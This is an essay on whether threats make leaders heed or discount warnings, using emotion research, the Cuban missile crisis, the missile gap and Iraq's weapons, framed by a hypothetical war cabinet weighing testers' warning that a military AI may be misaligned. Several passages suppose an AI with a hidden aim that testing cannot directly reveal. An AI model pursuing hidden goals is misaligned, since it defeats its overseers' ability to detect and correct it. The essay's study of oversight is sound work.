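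Reading a rival newspaper is also easier than facing a person who disagrees. *Emotion, Motivation, and Social Information Seeking About Politics*, which used two sets of American election surveys, found that fear was a poor predictor of whether people discussed politics with those on the other side. A tester will usually deliver bad news about an AI in person. An anxious minister might read the test report in private but still avoid the meeting where the tester could explain it.

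### How anger differs from anxiety

The theory's founders at first treated anger as part of anxiety. Valentino and colleagues were among those who argued for separating the two, and Marcus later joined Valentino in doing so. In *Applying the Theory of Affective Intelligence to Support for Authoritarian Policies* (2019), Marcus, Valentino and colleagues studied French elections held at times of heightened threat, including after the 2015 terrorist attacks. They found that fear weakened the influence of conservative ideology and authoritarian leanings on support for the far right, while anger strengthened it.

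Their explanation is that people facing a familiar threat often become angry and fall back on responses they have already mastered. They also think that anger is often the main reaction to danger, and that people can be angry and anxious at once. If they are right, an enemy may make leaders less alert to warnings, contrary to the hopeful view. Leaders in the second year of a war know their enemy well and have practised their responses. They may be more angry than anxious, and so more attached to the weapons and plans they already have.

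Many psychologists explain the difference by how a person sees the situation. As Coan and colleagues summarize it, people feel fear when they are uncertain and have little control, and anger when they can blame someone for a bad outcome and feel able to act. The researchers expected both emotions to make people search, but for different things. In spring 2011, they recruited 303 volunteers around three American universities and paid each $30 to take part in a simulated presidential election.

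Some of the volunteers first saw a mock news report about Al Qaeda's past attacks and possible future ones. Some of this group then wrote a few sentences on why terrorism made them afraid, and others on why it made them angry. During the simulated campaign, the volunteers chose what to read about the candidates, and the software recorded their choices. Those who had seen the terrorism report looked for more information about terrorism. Anger led people to turn sooner to aggressive policies, while fear directed them more towards defensive ones.

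The sample was small and did not represent the American public, and earlier studies of the same idea had produced mixed results. Still, the study suggests that it may be more useful to ask what each emotion makes people look for than which emotion makes them search more. Angry ministers might study the enemy's radar sites late into the night and regard the testers' report as a distraction. Frightened ministers might be more interested in the report, because a fault in their own targeting system affects their defence.

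### How large the effects are

Two teams published meta-analyses in 2024, pooling the results of many earlier studies. In *A Meta-Analytic Assessment of the Effects of Emotions on Political Information Search*, Funck and Lau found weak but statistically reliable links between anxiety, anger and enthusiasm and people's own reports of searching for information. They found no link with anxiety or enthusiasm when researchers measured the searching objectively. This matches the 2008 experiment, in which people who felt more attentive did not read more. Anxiety may make people feel that they are following events closely, whether or not they are.

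Funck and Lau also looked at how voters made their decisions, and found little reliable sign that emotions changed how much people relied on mental shortcuts rather than evidence. This is a more serious problem for the theory than the lack of a link with information search, because interrupting a habit is supposed to help people decide on better grounds.

Graf and colleagues did a broader review. They gathered 66 publications with 486 effect sizes and more than 100,000 participants, and counted information seeking, attention to politics, discussion and knowledge as learning. Many publications did not report results in a usable form, so the averages draw on only 36 publications with 259 effect sizes. The 2008 experiments of Valentino and colleagues were among those they had to leave out.

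Each result is a correlation, r, which ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no association. The brackets give the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data.

| Emotion | Surveys at one point in time | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 0.03 (−0.02 to 0.07) | 0.06 (−0.04 to 0.15) |
| Anger | 0.06 (0.01 to 0.12) | 0.11 (0.03 to 0.19) |
| Enthusiasm | 0.10 (0.01 to 0.19) | 0.00 (−0.06 to 0.07) |

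These effects are small. If half the people in an experiment were angry, half were calm, and half of the whole group learned a lot, a correlation of 0.11 would mean that about 55% of the angry people learned a lot, compared with 45% of the calm ones. For anxiety, the experimental average gives about 53% and 47%, and the interval runs from a slight disadvantage for anxious people (48% against 52%) to a moderate advantage (57% against 43%). The data are therefore consistent with anxiety helping a little or having no effect.

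Only the results for anger are statistically reliable, but the intervals for anger and anxiety overlap a good deal, so this is not good evidence that anger is better for learning. Graf and colleagues also searched for features that explained why studies differed, and the particular emotion was not one of them. They note that some studies found the link with anger mainly for information that agreed with people's existing opinions. Angry people may be collecting arguments for their own side, which would not lead them to seek out unwelcome information.

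One of the checks by Graf and colleagues gives more support to the idea that anxiety has an effect. Small published studies usually exaggerate an effect, because small studies that find nothing often go unpublished. In the published experiments on anxiety, however, the small studies found weaker effects than the large ones. Graf and colleagues fitted a line to the results, which projects an effect of about 0.18 for a hypothetical study of unlimited size. The projection is uncertain because the experiments varied enormously, but it is a reason not to treat the low average as proof that anxiety has no effect.

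Graf and colleagues found no sign that the way researchers measured learning made a difference, so they do not confirm Funck and Lau's contrast between reported and observed search. But only 17% of the effect sizes they gathered came from observed behaviour, so a real difference could be hard to detect. On the narrow question of whether anxious people search more, Funck and Lau's result deserves more weight because they separated what people did from what they said they did.

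### From voters to leaders

None of these experiments tested a minister or a general. About a third of the studies that Graf and colleagues gathered used students, and 71% took place in the United States. Political scientists have studied voters' emotions much more than policymakers' emotions. Historians have studied how leaders sought information in real crises, but that work is a separate literature.

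Leaders have a much stronger reason to search than voters do. One vote almost never decides an election, so a voter loses little by staying ignorant, and it may take some anxiety to get them reading at all. A minister's decision about the AI could lose a battle, so a conscientious minister might ask for the test logs even when calm, and anxiety would then add little. The small effects of anxiety among voters might therefore be even smaller among leaders.

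Unlike voters, who have to do the reading themselves, leaders have staffs. A minister can ask one question and put thirty analysts to work on it, so even a slight increase in curiosity could produce a great deal of information. But the staff decide what to report back, and they may worry more about angering the minister than about the AI. A lack of information is also not always the problem, as Admiral Kimmel's joke about the missing Japanese carriers shows.

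Secrecy makes it harder to consult opposing views. An anxious Russian could ask for an opposition newspaper's article on COVID, but a minister can't look up a second opinion on a classified targeting system. Few people have clearance to examine it, and many of those work for the army that uses it or the company that sells it. Outside critics may be more independent, but they haven't seen the test results. A government that wants its ministers to hear unwelcome views during a war would probably have to give some independent experts clearance before the war started.

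Responsibility may encourage leaders to read the testers' report without making them read it fairly. In an online study of a presidential election, 56% of partisans looked at information from the candidate they opposed, according to the University of Michigan's *People seek balanced political information to defend their positions*. As the title indicates, people may look at both sides to argue better for their own. A minister who expects to face an inquiry after the war has good reason to study the report closely, but may be looking for flaws in it. Reading it for that purpose is still better than not reading it, because someone trying to rebut a finding occasionally discovers that they can't.

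Leaders may also be more prone to anger than the public is. They command armies, so they feel more able to act, and in a war they can name the enemy responsible. A fault that arose by accident in an AI's training is uncertain and unintended, so it should cause more anxiety than anger, and anxiety is more likely to lead to an open-minded search. But a minister who blames the fault on a saboteur or a careless supplier may still be angry.

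## The Cuban missile crisis as the leading example of careful attention

In the autumn of 1962 the Soviet Union secretly began installing nuclear missiles in Cuba that could reach much of the United States. President Kennedy learned of them on October 16. He and his advisers, the ExComm, debated in secret for six days before he announced a naval blockade. On October 28 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. People who think danger sharpens judgement often cite those thirteen days. Kennedy secretly taped many of the meetings, so we can check much of what his advisers said. But his government had received a warning in August and mostly discounted it.

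### McCone's hunch and the missing photographs

John McCone, the director of the CIA, told colleagues on August 10 that the Soviets might put offensive missiles in Cuba. *The "Photo Gap" that Delayed Discovery of Missiles* (Holland, 2005) describes how McCone repeated this warning to Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, and then twice to Kennedy. McCone reasoned that the Soviets were behind in nuclear missiles and wanted to catch up. On August 29 a U-2 spy plane photographed launch sites in Cuba for anti-aircraft missiles. McCone thought the Soviets wanted them there to stop American planes from seeing what came next. Nearly everyone else was less alarmed, since the Soviets had given the same weapons to other client states.

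After seeing Kennedy on August 23, McCone left Washington to get married, and he kept arguing by cable from his honeymoon in France. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the cables shows that on September 7 he asked for frequent flights because he had a "hunch" about missiles that could hit the American southeast. On September 10 he wrote that such expensive air defences made little sense unless the Soviets had something to hide behind them. He sent three more cables in the next ten days. His deputy, Marshall Carter, replied that the CIA's own estimators found other explanations more reasonable. On September 19 the intelligence agencies issued a formal estimate, SNIE 85-3-62, which judged the kind of missiles McCone suspected unlikely because the Soviets had never taken so great a risk.

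Meanwhile, the government was making it harder to find out who was right. U-2s had been flying the length of Cuba twice a month. On September 10 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, asked the committee that planned the flights how much the country would lose by keeping the planes offshore. He also asked whether any of the planners might want to provoke an incident. That same day Rusk argued that if Cuba shot down a U-2, Americans would demand an invasion and the rest of the world would condemn the United States.

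U.S. officials replaced the one long U-2 flight left for September with four short ones, none of which covered western Cuba. Bad weather then delayed the short flights. Missile equipment reached San Cristóbal, in the west, on September 17 or 18, but no U-2 photographed the area until October 14.

Kennedy's advisers had some reason to be wary of McCone. He was a conservative Republican in a Democratic government, and in August he had proposed staging a fake attack on the American base at Guantánamo as a pretext for overthrowing Fidel Castro. Because he wanted an invasion, he may have been too quick to believe there were missiles in Cuba. That was a reason to check his claim, but the advisers had just given up the best means of doing so.

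CIA officers knew that other officials might dismiss a warning because of its source, a bias that Kahneman and Renshon call reactive devaluation. A Cuban agent had reported secret work near San Cristóbal that was believed to involve missiles, and two refugees had described large missiles heading that way. The officers asked a colonel from the Defense Intelligence Agency to put forward the request for a flight so that it would not look like a CIA scheme.

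The government also sounded more watchful than it was. On September 17 Rusk told senators that the government had "very firm information" about missile sites. A week earlier, he had helped cut back the flights that supplied that information.

### Kent's defence of the estimate

Sherman Kent chaired the board that prepared the September estimate. In *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964), a secret article that the CIA later released, Kent admitted that his analysts had reached the wrong conclusion but denied that they had ignored evidence. The CIA's inspector general had reviewed more than a thousand reports from the six months before October 14 and found eight that could be related to offensive weapons. Kent thought that two or three of those should have made the analysts stop and reconsider, but none of these had arrived by September 19.

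Without direct evidence, the analysts had relied on past Soviet behavior. Khrushchev had been careful in earlier crises, and putting missiles in Cuba looked like a blunder. They missed his decision, Kent wrote, because "we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake". Kent also rejected the remedy of always assuming the worst. He argued that leaders would tire of hearing "wolf" and ignore a real warning, or panic and choose a bad policy.

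The Cuban case is a good argument against simply lowering the threshold for alarm. McCone was right about Cuba, but one correct hunch doesn't show that he could tell true warnings from false ones. He was also wrong to think the Soviets had sent the anti-aircraft missiles to keep U-2s from finding the nuclear ones. They had sent them to protect the nuclear missiles from bombing, and Khrushchev mistakenly expected camouflage to hide those missiles from the U-2s.

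Kent is less convincing about the photographs. He wrote that September's pictures showed no missiles and had repeatedly proved observers on the ground wrong. But after September 5 the planes avoided western Cuba, so their pictures could not have shown missiles at San Cristóbal.

Nor did the missiles have to be likely for a flight to be worthwhile. On October 9 an air force colonel put the odds of losing a U-2 over Cuba at one in six. Let L be the harm from losing a plane, V the benefit of finding the missiles early and p the probability that they are there. If a flight is sure to find any missiles, it is worth making when

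pV > L/6, or p > L/(6V).

If early discovery was worth twice the harm from losing a plane, the flight would be worthwhile if the chance of missiles was above one in twelve, or about 8%. Kennedy's advisers could therefore have accepted Kent's view that missiles were unlikely and still sent the planes. They may have thought the harm from losing a plane was enormous, because Rusk feared that a shootdown would lead to war. But the value of early discovery was large too. Holland estimates that if the discovery had come a week or ten days later, Kennedy would have learned at the same moment that the missiles existed and that some could already be fired.

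### From air strike to blockade

Photo analysts identified the missiles on October 15, and the ExComm first met late the next morning. Kennedy leaned towards an attack almost at once. The JFK Library's *President Kennedy's appointments, October 16, 1962*, a transcript of that meeting, shows him numbering the options, with an air strike on the missiles alone as the first. Near the end he said, "We're certainly going to do number one."

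President Kennedy's advisers had already begun to find problems with an air strike. General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told him a strike would never destroy everything. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said it would have to come before the missiles were ready to fire and would have to hit Cuba's airfields as well, perhaps killing two or three thousand Cubans. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, expected the Soviets to send more missiles and threaten to retaliate against Turkey or Iran. When the president seemed to have settled on bombing, Bundy asked whether he had definitely ruled out a political approach.

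*Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*, a transcript edited by Naftali and Zelikow, shows that they were vigilant that evening and questioned the evidence itself. Bundy said that acting on a bad guess would be catastrophic and asked Carter, "How do we really know what these missiles are?" Rusk wanted to be sure that the analysts had seen actual missiles and not boxes. McNamara said he had tried that day, with experts, to prove that these were not medium-range missiles, and had failed. Kent's estimate had also gone through at least eight stages of review, but his reviewers had no photograph of San Cristóbal to test it against.

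McNamara also suggested a course between diplomacy and bombing, a blockade to keep out further weapons while American planes openly watched the island.

Two days later, the advisers had new photographs that showed sites for longer-range missiles. Looking carefully at the evidence made Taylor more willing to go to war. According to the transcripts in Naftali and Zelikow (2001), *The Presidential Recordings*, he had been far from convinced the day before that an invasion would be necessary. He now thought that only diplomacy or an invasion could stop the building work, because planes can't destroy "a hole in the ground". "I'm impressed with how our minds have changed on this in 24 hours," he said.

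Others became more cautious. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, preferred a blockade because a strike would kill Russians and make it hard for Khrushchev to back down. Robert Kennedy said that after the United States had spent 15 years promising never to strike first, a surprise attack on a small country would be "a hell of a burden to carry". McNamara said he was leaning towards the blockade too.

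They also questioned the blockade option. Robert Kennedy repeatedly asked McNamara whether a blockade would let the Soviets finish the missiles already in Cuba, and McNamara conceded that work would continue. McNamara complained that nobody had thought any course of action through, and proposed that separate groups work out the main ones in detail.

In a note he dictated near midnight, President Kennedy said that opinions had "obviously switched" from a strike to a blockade. He also noted that Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, still wanted to bomb the missiles, and that Bundy wanted to do nothing because he feared the Soviets would respond by seizing West Berlin.

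In under three days, Kennedy went from being almost certain he would order bombing to choosing a blockade, after hearing objections to both. This is a clear example of leaders under threat listening to arguments they had not started with. Most of the objections, though, were about what the Soviets would do, and his advisers spent far less time on what American forces might do by mistake.

### Kennedy's order to the Jupiter crews

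Kennedy worried about some of his own weapons, the 15 Jupiter nuclear missiles that the United States had in Turkey. He feared that the Soviets might attack them in reprisal for American action in Cuba, and that the crews might mistake a limited attack for the start of a general war and fire. According to History News Network's *The President Makes Certain that His Orders Have Been Carried Out*, on October 20 he told Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defence, to have the Joint Chiefs send the crews new orders not to fire without his approval.

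On October 22 Nitze reported that the Chiefs thought their existing orders were sufficient and that a new one would weaken them. He added that under NATO's plans a Soviet nuclear attack required the immediate execution of the "EDP". When Kennedy asked what that was, Nitze said it was the European Defense Plan, "which is nuclear war". He assured Kennedy that nothing could happen without a presidential order, but Kennedy would not take the Chiefs' word for it and told him, "Well, let's do it again, Paul."

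Within an hour Taylor had cabled NATO's commander to make sure nobody fired the Jupiters without the president's specific authorization. If anyone tried, American custodians were to destroy or disable the missiles.

Here a leader facing an enemy became more suspicious of his own side's weapons and kept pressing after his experts told him not to worry. He had already ordered locks for American nuclear weapons that June. The episode is the best evidence from October 1962 against the discounting thesis, but it is a fairly easy case, because repeating an order took one cable and deprived the armed forces of nothing they needed that week. In the threshold rule, F was close to zero, so even a remote chance of an unauthorized launch justified acting.

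Kennedy was also worried about a familiar danger, that people would misunderstand an attack. He did not have to imagine that a missile might have aims of its own. Because the Soviets never attacked the Jupiters, nobody knows whether the crews would have fired. Kennedy's suspicion was sensible, but it doesn't show how well he could distinguish a true warning about his own weapons from a false one.

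### The two letters

By Friday, October 26, the blockade had stopped Soviet ships but not the work on the missile sites. In a long, rambling letter that day, Khrushchev hinted that he would withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. On Saturday, in a second letter, he publicly demanded that the Americans also remove their Jupiter missiles from Turkey. The same day, an anti-aircraft missile brought down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot, and another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace.

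*The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Welch and Blight, 1987) uses a newly released transcript to correct earlier accounts of Saturday, 27 October 1962. Former officials had written as if nobody seriously considered trading the American Jupiter missiles in Turkey for the Soviet missiles in Cuba. In the transcript, Kennedy kept returning to the idea. He thought most people would find the trade fair, that the Jupiters were obsolete, and that America's allies would blame it for refusing if war followed. Many of his advisers objected that a public trade would look like selling out Turkey.

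Kennedy also believed that Khrushchev would insist on the trade. Thompson, the only person present who knew the Soviets well, argued that he might not. Kennedy reluctantly agreed to accept the first letter's terms and ignore the second. An expert had changed the president's mind at the worst moment of the crisis, when theories of stress predict that people will stop listening.

Kennedy did not rely on Thompson's judgement alone. That evening he sent his brother to the Soviet ambassador with a private assurance that the Jupiters would soon leave Turkey. He also had Rusk prepare a statement that the head of the United Nations could use to propose a public trade if all else failed. The full ExComm did not know about either move. Khrushchev accepted the next morning.

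Welch and Blight say that Kennedy turned out to be too pessimistic about Soviet bargaining. That seems only half right, since Khrushchev did get a secret promise about the Jupiters. We can't tell whether he would have settled for Thompson's terms without it. The ExComm's open discussion helped produce the blockade and the reply to the first letter, but a few people worked out part of the settlement without the group's knowledge.

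### What the ExComm did not know

The National Security Archive's *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis* says that American analysts spotted short-range Luna missiles in Cuba on October 25. American policymakers did not learn until 1992 that nuclear warheads for these missiles had been on the island during the crisis. If Kennedy had ordered the invasion that some advisers wanted, his troops might have faced nuclear weapons that neither he nor his advisers knew about. The CIA had also failed to find all the longer-range missile sites, according to the University of Virginia Press' *Introduction to The Presidential Recordings of John F. Kennedy, Volume 4*.

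The advisers also lacked information about their own forces. Welch and Blight report that the general in charge of America's nuclear bombers broke standard procedure by broadcasting a high alert uncoded, where the Soviets could hear it. McNamara did not learn of this until 1987.

Careful deliberation could not have supplied these facts, but it could favour choices, such as the blockade, that would do less harm if something important was missing. Robert Lovett, a former defence secretary whom President Kennedy consulted on October 18, recalled Robert Kennedy arguing that the United States could always bomb the missiles later, but that if it began with bombing it might find that it had used too much force.

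### Was the ExComm as careful as Janis thought?

Janis, whose account of Pearl Harbor appeared earlier, treated the ExComm's deliberations as the opposite of groupthink. In 1961 Kennedy and many of the same men had approved the Bay of Pigs invasion, a disastrous attempt by CIA-backed exiles to overthrow Castro. Janis thought they did better in 1962 because Kennedy had changed how they worked. He stayed away from some meetings so that people would speak freely, brought in outsiders, split the group to develop rival plans and encouraged members to challenge one another. The tapes support much of this account, especially the arguments of October 18.

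The historian Barton Bernstein was much more critical in *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*. He found the discussions intellectually poor and often aimless. In his view, the advisers never worked out why Khrushchev had sent the missiles, dismissed secret diplomacy too quickly and gave little thought to accidents.

His complaint about Khrushchev's motives is the most serious. On October 16 Rusk passed on McCone's idea that Khrushchev wanted to balance American nuclear superiority and the missiles in Turkey, but nobody pursued it. Bernstein says that no one suggested Khrushchev might be protecting Cuba from an American attack. The National Security Archive says that later documents on secret American operations against Cuba strengthen the case that protecting Cuba was Khrushchev's main motive.

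Kent's analysts had similarly concluded in their September estimate that the Soviets were arming Cuba mainly to protect Castro from being overthrown by the United States. They were wrong about the missiles but perhaps right about the motive. A month later, the ExComm made little use of their conclusion about the motive.

Bernstein's other two complaints are too sweeping. On October 18 the advisers spent a long time discussing whether to send Khrushchev a private message, and Kennedy raised the possibility of offering to remove the Jupiters. Still, they mostly thought of the message as a warning before they used force. Charles Bohlen, another former ambassador to Moscow, argued in a letter that day for trying diplomacy first, but his proposal got little support.

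McNamara warned on October 16 that nobody knew how well the Soviets controlled their warheads, and two days later he said that someone might fire the missiles without Moscow's permission. Kennedy's order to the Jupiter crews addressed the same kind of danger. Notes published by the National Security Archive (2012) show civilian officials at the Pentagon working around the clock to prevent an accidental clash. Bernstein is right that dangerous mistakes happened anyway, including an American test launch of a long-range missile that Soviet observers might have mistaken for an attack.

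Sheldon Stern, a former Kennedy Library historian who studied the tapes closely, argued in *The Cuban Missile Crisis in American Memory* (2012) that President Kennedy often stood almost alone against advisers who wanted to use force, and that Robert Kennedy's famous memoir hid how warlike Robert himself had been. If Stern is right, the crisis may be better evidence about one unusually cautious president than about how danger affects leaders in general.

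*The Application of the Theory of Groupthink to the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Qureshi, 2026), a paper for the American Historical Association, disputes Janis's reading. Qureshi argues that the ExComm worked from the false premise that the missiles were part of a plot against West Berlin, and that the White House punished dissent. Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, wanted a peaceful settlement without even a blockade, and the White House smeared him as an appeaser.

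Stevenson had suggested early on that the United States consider trading away its missiles in Turkey, which is close to what Kennedy secretly did. McCone had been right, but he fared little better. By the following March the Kennedys suspected him of keeping the story of the missing photographs alive, and the president privately called him "a real bastard". Leaders can listen well during a crisis and still teach their staff afterwards that it is unwise to be right too early, so someone with doubts about an AI in the next war might hesitate to raise them.

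### Do other crises show the same thing?

A single crisis can't show whether careful deliberation leads to good results, since Kennedy may have been lucky. *Decision Making during International Crises* (Herek, Janis and Huth, 1987) compared 19 crises that American presidents had faced since the Second World War. The researchers used published histories to count how many of seven possible faults each decision showed, such as ignoring alternatives or searching poorly for information. Outside experts rated the outcomes. Decisions with more faults tended to have worse outcomes, both for American interests and for international conflict, with correlations of just over 0.6.

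With only 19 cases, a correlation of that size could reflect a true value anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.85. The histories may also make the deliberation behind failed policies seem worse than it was, because authors who know that a policy failed tend to look for what its makers did wrong.

Ratings of the missile crisis depend heavily on the sources used. Herek, Janis and Huth rated it among the better decisions. Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, objected that newer evidence revealed more faults than they had counted, and they replied that he had misjudged it. If specialists can't agree on the best-documented crisis of the period, the ratings of the other 18 crises are probably rough.

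Schafer and Crichlow (2010), in *Groupthink versus High-Quality Decision Making in International Relations*, later studied 39 foreign-policy cases under nine administrations and also found that better procedures went with better outcomes. Together the two studies make it fairly plausible that careful deliberation improves outcomes. They provide much weaker evidence on whether an enemy makes leaders deliberate carefully, because they mostly compare governments that already faced one. Brecher's study of Israel, described earlier, addresses that question more directly because it tracked how officials decided as stress rose, but it covers only two crises.

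The months before October 14 offer a more useful comparison. Kennedy's government faced the same enemy in September as in October, with mostly the same people in charge. In September they had a hunch from a man they distrusted, and they cut back the flights that could have tested it. Once they had photographs in October, they questioned everything from the missiles' range to their own first plan. They became careful because they had proof of a danger they could not explain away and still had several days to think, not simply because they faced an enemy.

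A report that an AI may be misaligned would probably resemble McCone's cables more than the U-2's photographs, because a hidden aim cannot be photographed. The testers might have a pattern of odd behaviour and an argument about what it meant, while other experts offered a more comfortable explanation. Kennedy's advisers were looking for Soviet missiles, which they already regarded as dangerous, whereas a war cabinet would have to give the same attention to a system that was helping it fight.

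## Threat inflation and excessive alarm

In September 1962 American analysts underrated the danger from Soviet missiles. Two or three years earlier they had greatly overrated it, a case of threat inflation. *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear* (Thrall and Cramer, 2009) defines threat inflation as attempts by elites to create more concern than disinterested analysis would justify, but leaders can also exaggerate a danger by mistake.

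Some scholars doubt that anyone can tell inflation from prudence except with hindsight. Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, lists four signs that people can look for at the time:

- The claims go beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible.
- The claims assume the worst on many points that have little to do with one another.
- Officials demand better evidence for reassuring reports than for alarming ones.
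- The argument is circular. For example, officials infer hidden weapons from a ruler's hostility, and then infer the hostility from the weapons.

### Why rivalry breeds alarm

Fear of blame is one reason officials inflate threats, since a missed attack is more likely to lead to an inquiry than a false alarm is. But intelligence agencies are blamed for false alarms too. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, point out that critics faulted American agencies for failing to link the available clues before September 11, 2001, and for reading too much into the evidence on Iraq. They use the term "accountability ping-pong" for this pattern, in which an agency lowers its threshold for issuing a warning after a miss and raises it after a false alarm, without getting any better at telling true warnings from false ones. On this account, blame pushes officials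 towards alarm mainly when the last error they remember was a miss.

Some people also gain from alarm. Suppose a $10 billion missile programme is useless. Its builders gain a great deal, while each of 200 million taxpayers loses $50, too little to justify the time needed to study the Soviet threat. The Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions* argues that this imbalance explains much of American threat inflation, but adds that alarmism rarely succeeds. Rivals for the same money can also expose an exaggeration, as when the air force corrects the army's account of an enemy to protect its own budget.

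Secrecy makes inflated threat estimates harder to correct. The enemy hides its forces, so outsiders can't show that a frightening estimate is wrong. The government also classifies its own analysts' doubts, so critics can't quote them.

Worst-case reasoning can also inflate threats. Thrall and Cramer describe the realist view that leaders can never be sure of a rival's intentions and so have to plan for the worst. Planning this way is sensible as long as leaders keep the size of a danger separate from its probability. In the threshold rule, M already includes the harm from a disaster, so an analyst who also rounds up the probability "to be safe" counts the same caution twice.

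In the earlier example of a war in which sabotage is the greater danger, leaders should withdraw the system if the probability that a warning is true is above 0.05. If the evidence supports only 0.02, they should keep it. An analyst who reports 0.10 instead, out of caution, will lead them to withdraw it needlessly.

### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was about to overtake the United States in intercontinental ballistic missiles, which can carry a nuclear warhead from one country to the other. John Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* compares the forecasts with what the Soviets deployed.

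| Forecast | Soviet ICBMs expected | What the Soviets had |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force in late 1957, for 1960 | 500 | 2 at the end of the year |
| CIA in early 1960, for the end of 1960 | 36 | 2 |
| CIA in early 1960, for mid-1961 | 100 | About 4 |

The last figure comes from a later American estimate, published by the State Department, that the Soviets had limited their first type of ICBM to four launchers at one complex. The CIA's forecast for the end of 1960 was therefore 18 times too high, and the Air Force's was 250 times too high. During the supposed gap, the United States never had fewer ICBMs deployed than the Soviet Union.

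The Air Force would operate the American missiles built in response, and its estimate stayed above the CIA's throughout. That fits the idea that people exaggerate threats when they gain from doing so, although Air Force analysts may have believed their figures. The CIA had less to gain, but its estimate was still far too high. It had guessed that Soviet factories would produce missiles at an "orderly" rate. The Soviets had probably decided to build only a few of their cumbersome first missiles and wait for a better one, according to a 1961 estimate in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*.

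In April 1960, a small group from the armed services and intelligence agencies reported that it could identify only one operational ICBM site in the Soviet Union. The official estimate at the time predicted 140 to 200 missiles on launchers by mid-1961. The agencies did not cut that figure decisively until September 1961, when they lowered it to between 10 and 25. Even that range was too high, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare.

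Soviet secrecy explains part of the error. In a briefing preserved in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'*, officials admitted that they did not know exactly how many ICBMs the Soviets had, and said the Soviets were doing all they could to hide the number. In a 1968 draft in the same file, the CIA said its estimates had contributed to the crisis but had not caused it. The agency was defending its own record, but its claim had some merit, since politicians had their own reasons to talk about a gap.

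The alarmists were right that the Soviets wanted a large force. The agencies later estimated that the Soviets would have more than 200 ICBM launchers by mid-1964. A warning can be right about an enemy's ambitions but years too early, and a government that believes the warning may spend those years racing against missiles that don't exist yet.

### Iraq's weapons

Before the American invasion of Iraq in March 2003, President George W. Bush and his officials said that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding his nuclear programme. American intelligence agencies had reached similar conclusions in October 2002. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, the 2005 report of a presidential inquiry, explains how the agencies went wrong.

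In 1990 analysts expected Iraq to need until the late 1990s to build a nuclear weapon. After the Gulf War of 1991 they learned that its programme was much larger than they had thought, and by 2002 they worried that Iraq might surprise them again. This looks like the swing that Tetlock and Mellers describe, in which a missed threat leads to a false alarm. Kaufmann thinks the estimates before 1991 were basically accurate, but even if he is right, analysts who believed they had missed something would still have overcorrected.

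The main evidence for a nuclear programme was Iraq's attempt to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which became known in early 2001. CIA analysts thought the tubes were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Experts at the Department of Energy thought they were for artillery rockets. The tubes had exactly the same dimensions and material as rocket tubes that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Iraq wanted 120,000 tubes, a number Kaufmann calls wildly excessive for enrichment.

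CIA analysts stressed that the tubes *could* be used in centrifuges. Army specialists in conventional weapons also supported them, wrongly judging the tubes a poor choice for rockets. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a likely "cover story". But Iraq would have said the same whether it was guilty or innocent, so its denial was not evidence either way. The Commission concluded that analysts had built a theory that almost nothing could disprove.

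The claim about biological weapons was even weaker. Nearly all the agencies' information about Iraq's supposed mobile laboratories came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. Doubts about him spread inside the agencies after October 2002 but never reached Colin Powell, the secretary of state, who presented the laboratories to the United Nations in February 2003. One officer recalled warning the CIA's director, George Tenet, by telephone before the speech. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*, the officer said Tenet answered "yeah, yeah" and said he was exhausted. Tenet did not recall the warning.

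Officials then made weak reports sound strong. Kaufmann describes how the Bush administration released part of the October estimate shortly before Congress voted on the war, but kept forty caveats and dissents secret. One came from the State Department's analysts, who did not believe the tubes were for nuclear use. The government also paid an Iraqi exile group for intelligence, although the group stood to gain from Hussein's overthrow. When CIA and military analysts called such sources unreliable, the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, set up an office more willing to accept the sources' claims.

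More than 130 members of Congress attended hearings on Iraq in the summer and autumn of 2002, and none questioned the claim that it posed a nuclear threat. Public support for an invasion was 74% in November 2001, soon after the September 11 attacks, and fell to about 50% by August 2002. It rose to 66% by March 2003, after the administration had campaigned for war. The timing suggests that support fell as the shock of the attacks faded, then rose because officials gave people a new reason to be afraid.

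Kaufmann blames those officials more than the agencies, and reports dozens of complaints from intelligence staff about pressure to support the White House's line. The Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements, but its finding rests heavily on what analysts told it, and people may not admit, or even notice, giving in to pressure. The two accounts are also partly about different things, since the analysts could have made honest errors and officials could then have hidden how uncertain the analysts were.

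Scholars also disagree about why so few people objected. Kaufmann stresses the president's control of information and the fear that followed September 11. *Militarized Patriotism* (2007) rejects both explanations and emphasises the silencing of congressional opposition, which began in early 2002. If that is right, unclassified dissents might not have changed much, because politicians would still have been afraid to use them.

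### Operation RYaN

In 1981 Soviet intelligence services went on alert for an American surprise nuclear attack. Their programme for collecting signs of such an attack was called RYaN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. Fischer's CIA study *A Cold War Conundrum* links the fear behind it to the lasting trauma of June 1941, when Germany took the Soviet Union by surprise.

Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, later said that Moscow sent its officers lists of things to watch, such as how many lights were on at the defence ministry late at night. Most of the officers he knew doubted that an attack was coming, but they reported alarming signs because they had orders to. The reports made Moscow more alarmed, and it asked for more of them.

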